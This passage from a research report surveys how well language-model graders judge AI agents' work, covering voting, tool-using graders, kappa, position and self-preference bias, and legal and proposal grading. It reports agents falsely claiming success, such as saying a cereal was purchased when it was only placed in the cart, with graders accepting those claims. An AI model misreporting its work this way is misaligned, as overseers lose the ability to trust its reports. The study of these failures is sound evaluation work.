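| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL. Both automatic methods put Qwen2.5-VL first.

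In *OpenComputer*, by contrast, code agreed with people more often than a grader model did. The results probably differ because the code examined different things. *OpenComputer*'s checker read the exact state of the application, while many of the web benchmarks' rules compared the agent's answer with a fixed string.

Lù and colleagues also read the cases that a GPT-4o grader got wrong and found that it had often accepted the agent's own account. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right box in the cart, reported that it had found the cereal, and stopped without buying it. The grader wrote that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal. In another run, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, but then stated that it had succeeded, and the grader repeated the claim.

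A sensible precaution is to tell the grader what counts as evidence. Peng and colleagues instructed the people labelling their transcripts to judge what the agent did rather than what it said it would do, and to look at both the tool call and its result. A grader model can get the same instructions, but a prompt alone may not make it follow them.

Side effects were even harder to judge. In tests with GPT-4o mini, experts confirmed at most about 7% of the side effects it flagged. All these graders are now old, so the kinds of error they made matter more than the exact rates.

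### One criterion and a long transcript

Im's grader had to give one verdict on a whole conversation. A developer can make grading easier by asking about one criterion at a time, as in the test by Peng and colleagues described earlier. Their 2,458 criteria include 843 about coding-agent transcripts, which average 49,400 tokens. This table shows the balanced accuracy of some of the 18 graders they tested.

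| Grader | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 89.3% | 70.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| Human reference | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best grader on each kind of material came close to the human reference. But a good result on reports is only weak evidence that a model will do well on transcripts. Qwen3.5-35B was only two points behind GPT-5.4 on reports but almost 19 points behind on transcripts.

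The human reference score for transcripts is also an average of two groups. Hired annotators scored 94.8% against the settled labels and the researchers' own team scored 86.2%, so GPT-5.4 did better than one group and worse than the other. Small differences between graders mean little because the agents had failed only 145 of the 843 criteria. Accuracy on those failures counts for half of the balanced score, so a few verdicts can move it by a point.

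These results look much better than Im's, partly because the questions were easier to settle. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no reference date. They also dropped compound criteria, so they would probably have cut "Did the agent follow the policy?" but might have kept "Did the agent look up the fare class before it cancelled?"

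Three cases illustrate the two common errors mentioned earlier, accepting partial evidence and adding requirements. One project rule required the agent to read a file before editing it. The agent edited a file it had just created, without reading it first, and Gemini passed this, apparently because the agent already knew the contents. Another criterion required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English. Claude Opus 4.7 added a requirement when grading a research report. The report described a filter for code copied from public sources, but the grader failed it for not calling the filter a necessary precaution.

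Which error is more common depends on the model and the material. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding transcripts, often treating optional steps as compulsory, but it was more lenient on reports and accepted partial reasoning. As on reports, the leading models made mostly different mistakes on transcripts, where the wrong verdicts of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview overlapped by an average of only 20.6%. Disagreement between two of them therefore gives a developer an easy way to find verdicts that a person should check.

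Rewording the prompt can change the results, but unpredictably. When Peng and colleagues told graders to pass a criterion only if the agent had met it explicitly and completely, Qwen3.5-27B gained 11.8 points on transcripts and Kimi K2.6 lost 9.2.

### Fewer calls or more votes

Judging every criterion separately is expensive because the grader has to read the whole transcript each time. Grouping criteria in one prompt saves money but can make grading transcripts much less accurate. With five criteria in a prompt, five of the six graders tested lost between 20 and 35 points of accuracy. With two, Kimi K2.6 still lost 20 points, though Seed 2.0 Pro lost only 2.

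These figures come from a fifth of the data, which would include only about 29 failed criteria from transcripts if the mix was the same as in the full set. Such a small sample makes the results noisy. For example, GPT-OSS-120B apparently gained 6.6 points with three criteria in a prompt and lost 15.4 with four. The large losses are too consistent across models to be chance, but this evidence is too weak to justify choosing between three criteria and four.

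A developer can also spend more by asking the same question several times and taking the majority verdict. If a grader is right on a particular criterion with probability p, and its answers vary independently, the majority of k votes (k being odd) is right with probability

P(k) = Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than k/2

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j votes out of k. For a criterion with p = 0.7, three votes raise the chance of a correct verdict to 0.78 and five raise it to 0.84. If p is 0.3, three votes lower it to 0.22 and five to 0.16. Voting removes random errors and makes consistent ones more certain.

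In the experiments, most of the gain came within three to five votes. On transcripts, five votes improved DeepSeek V4 Flash by 4.3 points and Kimi K2.6 by 3.0, but Seed 2.0 Pro by only 0.3. On reports, no grader gained more than 1.1 points from five votes. GPT-OSS-120B got worse on transcripts as the votes increased, losing 3.6 points by the ninth, because it was usually wrong on about a fifth of the criteria and more votes made those errors nearly certain.

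Suppose a grader checks a 49,400-token transcript against 12 criteria. If each criterion gets its own prompt and five votes, the grader reads the transcript 60 times, which uses about 3 million tokens. It would make sense for most developers to ask about each criterion separately first, and to save the extra votes for criteria on which the grader's answers vary.

### Graders that gather their own evidence

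Collecting more votes from graders can't make up for evidence missing from the prompt. If a transcript ends with "file saved", a grader that sees only the transcript can't check whether the file exists. One solution is to make the grader an agent too, with tools to open files, query the database or search the web.

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe the difference formally. An ordinary grader model computes

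verdict = J(x, C)

where x is the work and C is everything else in the prompt, such as a rubric. A grader that gathers evidence goes through a series of steps instead:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ), oₜ = Ω(aₜ), sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), verdict = g(s_T)

At step t, the grader has the information sₜ, which at the start is just the work and the prompt. It uses a policy π to choose a check aₜ, such as opening a file, and adds the result oₜ to its information. After the last step T, it gives a verdict based on everything it has found. The checks can follow a fixed list, or the grader can choose each one based on the last result.

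Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, built an early system of this kind. They gave three coding agents 55 small AI development tasks with a total of 365 requirements, such as saving images at a certain resolution in a certain folder. For each requirement, the grader maps the project's files, finds and reads the relevant ones, and decides whether the agent met it. Three experts judged the same work separately and then debated their differences until they agreed. The table shows the graders' agreement with that consensus when they had the finished files but no transcripts.

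| Agent graded | Ordinary grader model | Grader that finds and reads files | Average expert before the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 84.2% | 88.5% | 89.3% |
| GPT-Pilot | 65.3% | 83.9% | 84.9% |
| OpenHands | 60.4% | 90.4% | 85.7% |

MetaGPT met only 22% of its requirements, so a grader that failed every one would have scored 78%, not far below the ordinary grader's 84.2%. For the other two agents, access to the right files made a large difference.

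Zhuge and colleagues added the grader's abilities one at a time. On OpenHands, a grader that only answered the question agreed with the experts 65.0% of the time. Adding a map of the project raised agreement to 76.0%, reading files raised it to 82.2%, and locating the files for each requirement raised it to 90.4%. A memory of earlier verdicts made the grader worse, because one mistake led to others. Grading all three agents' work cost $30.58 and took about two hours, while the experts needed 86.5 hours.

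Those agents wrote a few hundred lines of code at most, so it isn't obvious that the method carries over to larger work. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 516 runs from 155 tasks, covering web research, files and databases, and office software. For the files, databases and office tasks, a program repeats the agent's actions to recreate the final state, which the grader can then inspect. With tools, GPT-5 mini's F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The best model without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1, so tools can, but don't always, make up for a weaker model.

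GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on presentation slides but only 2 on databases. Its F1 scores on files and databases, 67.5 and 67.3, were barely higher than a grader would get by passing every run. About half of those runs had succeeded, so such a grader would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 67. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 73 on both. Letting the grader make more tool calls improved its verdicts, but more reasoning effort didn't reliably help.

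Tools are less useful when the text already contains what the grader needs. You et al. compared five tool-using or multi-step graders on benchmarks that mostly involve picking which of two answers people prefer, and found uneven gains. A grader can judge the board briefing's tone from the text alone, but it needs tools to check whether the agent saved the briefing in the right folder.

A program can also collect the evidence and leave only the verdict to a model. *PaperBench* copies the agent's submission to a fresh machine and runs it there, so that results the agent merely typed into a file don't count as reproduced. A grader model then judges the criteria one by one. It ranks the submission's files by relevance and reads the top ten. For a criterion about results, it sees the run's log and output files, and for one about the method, it sees the source code.

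Starace and colleagues compared this grader's verdicts with human verdicts on attempts to replicate five papers. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, the grader had an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts. The larger o1 reached 0.84 but cost $830 per paper instead of $66. They say the grader is still less accurate than an expert.

Running the code is expensive, so the benchmark also has a cheaper version that grades only the source code. The o1 agent's scores on the two versions had a correlation of just 0.48. A grader that reads a program can often tell whether it looks right, but someone has to run it to find out whether it reproduces the paper's results.

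## How closely grader models agree with people

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions with pairs of answers that people had compared. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of the comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other. Developers soon adopted grader models widely. GPT-4 is long out of date, but researchers still test graders on MT-Bench, and newer results show how much the agreement rate depends on what researchers count.

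### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 grader models by nine providers. Each judgement was a choice between two answers, and the pairs came from three benchmarks.

- **MT-Bench** has 2,391 comparisons in which experts named the answer they preferred or declared a tie.
- **JudgeBench** has 350 pairs on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Its labels depend on which answer is correct, not on which one people like.
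- **RewardBench** has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

Norman and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers in RewardBench because the standard setup always puts the preferred answer first. Without shuffling, a grader that always picked the first answer would score 100%, and kappa would be 0 for every grader, however good, because it doesn't count agreement with labels that never vary.

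The table shows seven of the graders, with raw agreement first and kappa second.

| Grader | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9%, 0.511 | 96.4%, 0.841 | 95.6%, 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8%, 0.489 | 95.6%, 0.875 | 94.3%, 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1%, 0.465 | 66.4%, 0.283 | 89.2%, 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6%, 0.457 | 81.2%, 0.606 | 94.0%, 0.879 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2%, 0.435 | 83.1%, 0.653 | 93.7%, 0.873 |
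| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8%, 0.430 | 86.8%, 0.715 | 92.0%, 0.834 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0%, 0.406 | 64.5%, 0.289 | 82.9%, 0.616 |

Llama 3.3 matches people's preferences on MT-Bench almost as often as the best graders, but on JudgeBench it picks the correct answer only 66% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. Ranked by kappa, it falls from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rises from seventeenth to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are in the top four on all three benchmarks.

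Some of this movement is noise. On MT-Bench, 17 of the 21 graders have raw agreement between 82.5% and 85.1%, with standard errors of at least 0.7 points, so the order within that group means little. Llama's drop on JudgeBench is far too large to be noise. A grader can evidently prefer the same briefings as a company's board and still be unable to tell whether a briefing's profit figure follows from the accounts. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a grader on at least two benchmarks, one about preferences and one about correctness.

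Models that can reason ran with their reasoning switched off or limited, so GPT-5.4 and several others might do better on JudgeBench in normal use.

### How 85% agreement became a kappa of 0.48

The study's main claim is that raw agreement greatly overstates how well graders discriminate. On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every grader, and a grader with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48.

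Correcting for chance can't explain the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48. If two verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Three equally common verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie), to which Norman and colleagues attribute the gap, would lower chance agreement to about one third and raise kappa to 0.78, even further from 0.48.

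The likely explanation is that the two measures cover different comparisons. Norman and colleagues calculated raw agreement only where people had named a winner, as Zheng and colleagues had done, but kappa seems to include ties. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 support this, because MT-Bench is the only one of the three benchmarks with ties.

| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
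|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.937 |
| Kappa implied by two balanced verdicts | 0.664 | 0.662 | 0.874 |
| Kappa reported | 0.435 | 0.653 | 0.873 |

The simple formula is almost exact on the benchmarks without ties but far off on MT-Bench, even though raw agreement is nearly the same on MT-Bench and JudgeBench.

Even a modest share of ties can lower kappa considerably if the grader never declares one. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of briefings, preferring the first briefing in 40 pairs, the second in 40, and neither in 20. A grader that never declares a tie chooses each position half the time and agrees with people on 68 of the 80 pairs that have a winner. Without the ties, its raw agreement is 68/80 = 0.85 and its kappa is 0.70. With the ties, it agrees on 68 of 100 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or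 about 0.47.

In this example, the correction for chance accounts for 15 of the 38 points between 0.85 and 0.47, and the ties account for the other 23. When one briefing is better, the grader is therefore more reliable than you would expect from a kappa of 0.48. The lower figure still matters to a developer comparing two agents, because a grader that picks a winner where people see a tie may report an improvement that doesn't exist.

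### Position, length and repetition

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure it, Norman and colleagues showed graders each MT-Bench pair in both orders and calculated

position bias = |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|

Every answer appears first once and second once, so a grader unaffected by position should choose the first answer half the time. Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, so models from the same company can differ a lot.

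The study also reports flip rate and test-retest reliability. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. Test-retest reliability measures how consistently a grader repeats its verdicts over three to five runs, where 1 means it always repeats them.

| Grader, on MT-Bench | Position bias | Flip rate | Test-retest reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 0.992 |
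| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 0.988 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 0.932 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 0.888 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 0.958 |

Qwen 3 8B gives the same verdict on repeated runs more consistently than any other grader in the study, but it also has the largest position bias. Both can be true because a grader that always chose the first briefing would give the same verdict on every run, for a perfect reliability of 1, and would reverse its verdict on every pair when the briefings were swapped.

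Minimax M2.7 changes its verdict on almost as many pairs as Qwen does when the order is swapped, but its net bias is close to zero because it favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others. A developer who checked only the net figure would miss how often the order decides the result.

The published bias figures seem too large for the stated formula. When a grader picks the same answer in both orders, each position gets one win, so only pairs whose verdict flips can create a bias. Without ties, the bias can't exceed half the flip rate, or about 0.095 for Qwen. The published numbers may be the difference between the two positions' shares of wins, which is twice either share's distance from 0.5. If so, Qwen chooses its favoured position about 60% of the time rather than 69%.

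The order of the answers matters more on hard questions. The average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, and Qwen's reached 36.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on only about 2% of JudgeBench pairs, a lower rate than on MT-Bench, probably because they could usually identify the correct answer.

Length bias is a tendency to prefer longer answers regardless of their quality. Norman and colleagues measured it as the correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the grader's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 graders, where 0 means no linear relationship, whereas studies from around 2023 had found large effects. But Norman and colleagues used one grading prompt on one set of pairs, and they warn against assuming the problem has gone away.

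A correlation between a grader's verdicts and answer length also can't show whether the grader is biased or judging well. If people prefer longer answers because those answers are more complete, a good grader's verdicts should correlate with length too. It is therefore more useful to compare the grader's verdicts with people's verdicts on the same pairs.

### Specialists who miss planted errors

Agreement with people is a good measure of a grader only if the people are right. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they are, using research reports written by agents. The people were specialists with doctoral-level training who had each published at least one peer-reviewed paper in the field as first author. Each specialist proposed six research questions, received reports on them, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. They then judged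 40 important or risky claims from each of those reports.

Huang and colleagues also mixed in hidden test claims, which made up a quarter of the total. The true ones were narrow statements they had checked against the cited source. They made the false ones by altering sentences from the reports, for example by reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualifier or citing the wrong source. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

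Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of the 143 test claims right. Because 120 of the claims were false, rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, if any rejection of a false claim counts as correct. The 60.8% therefore mostly reflects how easily a specialist can overlook a planted error in a long report.

The specialists' 60.8% accuracy doesn't measure how often they are right about ordinary claims, because 120 of the 143 test claims were false. Suppose they reached that score by accepting all 23 true claims and catching 64 of the false ones. Among the benchmark's other test-set claims, only 27% were unsupported. If those errors were as hard to spot as the planted ones, the same specialists would be right about 87% of the time.

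### Auditing the answer key

The specialists did much better when they reviewed evidence from a model. Huang and colleagues call this procedure Audit-then-Score. The specialists' first labels serve as a provisional answer key, and a model then checks every claim. Where the model disagrees with the key, it must submit a verdict with evidence, which the specialist compares with the reasons already on file. The key changes only if the new case is stronger. The model is then scored against the revised key.

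There were four rounds, one of specialists working alone and three of audits with progressively stronger models.

| Round | Model under review | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Test claims right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | General agent with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

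The specialists weighed the models' answers rather than simply deferring to them. The published percentages for the first audit imply that they accepted the model's correction on 32 of the 40 test claims that it had got right and they had got wrong. They switched to the model's wrong answer on four of the 23 claims that they had originally got right. The audited key was right on 115 claims, compared with 87 for the specialists alone and 104 for the model alone.

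The specialists and the model were both wrong on another 16 claims, and the audit corrected none of them. An audit like this can only correct errors that somebody notices, so it works best when the model and the people make different mistakes.

DeepFact-Eval, the verifier in the last two rounds, reads the whole report to interpret a claim, then plans several searches to cover the relevant literature. It summarises the documents it finds and queries each one for details the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again. The search-based graders described earlier mostly read only snippets.

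The table shows how often several verifiers matched the final key on the 621 test claims, all using GPT-4.1.

| Verifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten related claims at a time | 76.3% |
| GPT-Researcher, a general research agent | 69.1% |
| SAFE | 55.9% |
| VeriScore | 52.5% |

SAFE and VeriScore had lower raw accuracy than the roughly 60% that passing every claim would have scored, mainly because they rejected true claims for which they found no support. DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim, or $0.21 when it checked ten together. Its lead may be somewhat inflated, because its arguments were used in revising the answer key in two of the rounds.

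Huang and colleagues also tested the verifier on existing benchmarks. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it matched 84.6% of the labels. After they examined the disagreements and set aside those caused by faulty or ambiguous labels, its estimated accuracy rose to 94.7%. This is good evidence that some labels were bad. But reviewing only the disagreements can hardly lower the verifier's score, since it leaves out cases where the verifier and the label are both wrong.

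Errors in the human labels can hide how good a grader is. If people are right with probability h and a grader with probability g, and their errors on a yes-or-no question are independent, they agree with probability

hg + (1 − h)(1 − g)

A grader that is right on 95% of claims would agree with people on 86% of them if the people are right on 90%, but on only 68% if the people are right on 70%. Agreement will be higher if the grader and the people tend to make the same mistakes, which may make the grader look better than it is.

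### Law answers without a single right grade

An audit helps when a claim is true or false. Legal arguments are harder to grade, because two competent reviewers can read the same answer correctly and still value it differently. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers independently graded the same 45 written solutions to German law cases, using the same rubric and a scale from 0 to 100. On average, the highest and lowest scores for a solution were 23.9 points apart. With a pass mark of 50, the choice of reviewer could easily decide whether a middling answer passed.

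The grader model, GPT-5.4-mini, received the case, a reference solution and ten general criteria. On answers written by people, alone or with AI help, its scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the three reviewers' average score. Its pass/fail verdicts had a kappa of 0.60. On model-written answers, the correlation was 0.64.

It would be easy to conclude from this that the grader is more reliable than a person. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of automatic graders for legal answers, gives the reliability of a single BenGER reviewer as 0.63, measured by intraclass correlation. But the grader's 0.76 is its correlation with an average of three people, which is easier to match than one person's scores. If one reviewer's reliability is r, another reviewer's expected correlation with the average of k reviewers is roughly

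r√k / √[1 + (k − 1)r]

With r = 0.63 and k = 3, this is about 0.73. So the grader is about as close to the three reviewers as a fourth reviewer would be, which is a good result for a small model.

Nagl points out that studies rarely compare grader models and people on equal terms. They mostly score the model against the majority or average of people's judgments, but score people against one another. An average can be much more reliable than one person's grades. In a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays, a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had 0.96.

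Nagl and colleagues also ran a formal test of whether the grader could replace a reviewer. The test leaves out one reviewer at a time and checks whether the grader or that reviewer agrees more closely with the others. The grader gets a small advantage because people cost more, and it passes if it beats at least half of the reviewers. On human-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each beat three of the five reviewers, while four other models failed. Each reviewer had graded at most 21 solutions, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate runs from 15% to 95%, so the result leaves the question largely open.

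A grader model can also agree well with people on average and still make serious mistakes. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a grader model gave three model-written legal judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100, even though it had the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Three judgments are too few to estimate an error rate.

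### Work products and research proposals

Grader models tend to agree with people most when someone has already defined quality with clear criteria. The best grader that Peng and colleagues tested on research reports matched the settled human labels as well as people did, at about 95%. On whole work products in *GDPval*, the automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, close to the human level of only 71%.

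Model graders did less well on legal work. In JudgmentBench, another study in Nagl's review, practising attorneys graded answers that a model had deliberately written at three levels of quality. When the attorneys compared answers in pairs, their ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order. When they scored the same kind of answers with a rubric, the correlation was only 0.15. Comparing pairs helped a GPT-5.4 grader much less, with correlations of 0.38 for comparisons and 0.20 for the rubric. These results may not carry over to real work, where one answer can be better on one issue and worse on another.

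Research proposals are even harder to grade, because nobody knows yet which ones will succeed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, and four of them scored each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

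A researcher's first preference agreed with another researcher's only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues built the test from such preferences, using the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores also differed by at least two points.

To estimate how well a person would do, they took scores from researchers who had not been part of the same discussion and checked which proposal those scores favoured. The favoured proposal matched the label 77% of the time. This figure applies only to pairs on which one researcher saw a clear difference, so it is weak evidence of how often researchers agree on proposals in general.

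The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and every other model was within the range that guessing could produce. With 92 pairs, the standard error near 50% is about five points, so Fable 5's result is only just distinguishable from chance. Many pairs also share a proposal, so the evidence is weaker than 92 independent pairs would provide. Of the three newer models Sarah Wang tested in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

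More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. Some errors came from showing the models the question that had prompted each proposal. The instructions told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models' explanations often relied on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on pairs that shared a question rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

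A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More time would probably help with some of the disagreements between researchers, since in 17% of them one researcher had misread the proposal. But another 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems will behave or how well a technique will generalise, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count.

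## What sways a grader model besides quality

Some of a grader's disagreements with people consistently lean one way because the grader responds to something other than the quality of the work. This can be an answer's position in the prompt or, in older graders, its length. For a developer comparing two agents, a consistent error is worse than a random one because it favours the same agent every time, and more test cases won't average it out. The problem is most awkward when the grader is the same model as one of the agents.

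### A preference for its own writing

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models favour their own text because they can recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles that already had human-written summaries. Each model then saw its own summary next to one it had not written, and was asked separately which was better and which was its own. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

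All three models also tended to pick their own summaries as better. No humans judged the pairs, but some of these choices had to be wrong. If GPT-4 picks its own summary over GPT-3.5's in 70% of pairs, and GPT-3.5 picks its own in 60% of the same pairs, the two models disagree on at least 30% of them.

Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Training on examples from 500 articles raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognition, the more strongly it preferred its own work, though the researchers say this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as theirs, even when the label was false. The labels had no clear effect on the other set or on Llama 2.

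Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler explanation for self-preference, that graders favour familiar text. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each next word. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. Four of the six open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and about equally whether or not they had written them. Perplexities for GPT-4 weren't available, so they couldn't test the explanation on the model that most strongly favoured its own answers.

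### Separating favouritism from quality

A grader model may prefer its own briefing because that briefing is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) argues that this explains much of stronger models' preference for their own output.

Comparing a grader's choices with human votes doesn't automatically separate bias from quality. In Wataoka and colleagues' data, GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers but only 42.5% of the votes against them. They define bias as the difference, 0.52. But people had voted for GPT-4 in 88% of these pairs. If voters choose the worse answer by mistake 10% of the time, most of the votes against GPT-4 are mistakes, so a perfect grader would agree with only about 22% of them and have a measured bias of about 0.78.

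A better test has several graders score the same answers and compares each grader's scores with human labels or an objective check. It also measures how the grader scores equally bad answers from other models, because some graders are lenient with every model.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used code as the standard. Twelve models followed IFEval's instructions and solved programming problems from LiveCodeBench, then graded one another's work, and their own, on yes/no criteria that a program could also check. The measure is

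self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the grader passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A grader that passes 12% of its own failed outputs and 10% of those from other companies' models has a self-preference ratio of 1.2. On IFEval, most ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were clearly above 1. On the programming problems, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was the most accurate grader, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

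Strong models make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any grader to catch. When Pombal and colleagues compared only outputs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. A model may also misread a problem the same way when it writes and when it grades, which would make it a poor judge of its own work even without favouritism.

Familiarity didn't fully explain the results either. Among the programs most predictable to the nine open models, the average ratio was still 1.48. It was 1.88 for programs that the graders identified as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't, which supports the recognition explanation.

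Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a different control. They took questions on which the grader's own answer was worse than a rival's, and measured how likely the grader was to choose its own answer anyway. Then they replaced that answer with another model's equally unsuccessful one:

excess = P(chooses its own worse answer) − P(chooses another model's worse answer)

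On multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answer with an average probability of 35.5%, but this was only 0.3 points above the control, because the model was bad at judging questions it couldn't answer. Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answer with an average probability of 65.4%, which was 23.3 points above the control, so a real preference remained. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

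The control also changed the result for news summaries. GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones, though GPT-5, rather than people, decided which summaries were inferior. All the graders in this study are now old, and the larger ones tended to keep more of their self-preference with the control.

### Own-model preference in current graders

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

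rank bias = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from the model that wrote it

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. For example, if a model ranks its own answer second and the others rank it 3.5 on average, the bias is 1.5 places. The bias appeared with or without a rubric, and was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

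The study measures each grader's bias against the other graders' rankings, so it can't show which grader was right. A model that favours long lists of precautions will include them in its own answers and rank answers that contain them higher, which produces a positive bias even if it doesn't recognise its own answers. For a developer choosing between agents, the result is much the same either way, because the grader's own model gains more than one place out of eight.

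Other recent tests found little or no self-preference. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), GPT-OSS-120b scored its own summaries within 1.5 points of the consensus of three other graders. The summaries had similar lengths, and the test could have missed a small effect. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for its graders to favour their own model families. Lin's exam graders also showed no family preference when they had rubrics.

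How strongly a grader model favors its own output seems to depend on how much the criteria leave to judgment. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did, after adjusting for its general strictness. Pombal and colleagues found the preference stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy.

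### Labels that name the author

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the effect of writing style by having ten models select from prewritten sentences. Each model chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200, repeated this 30 times, and then graded all the selections from 1 to 7. Without labels, graders scored their own selections 0.003 points higher than others', after adjustment for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the graders. This figure excludes two graders that gave nearly everything the same scores.

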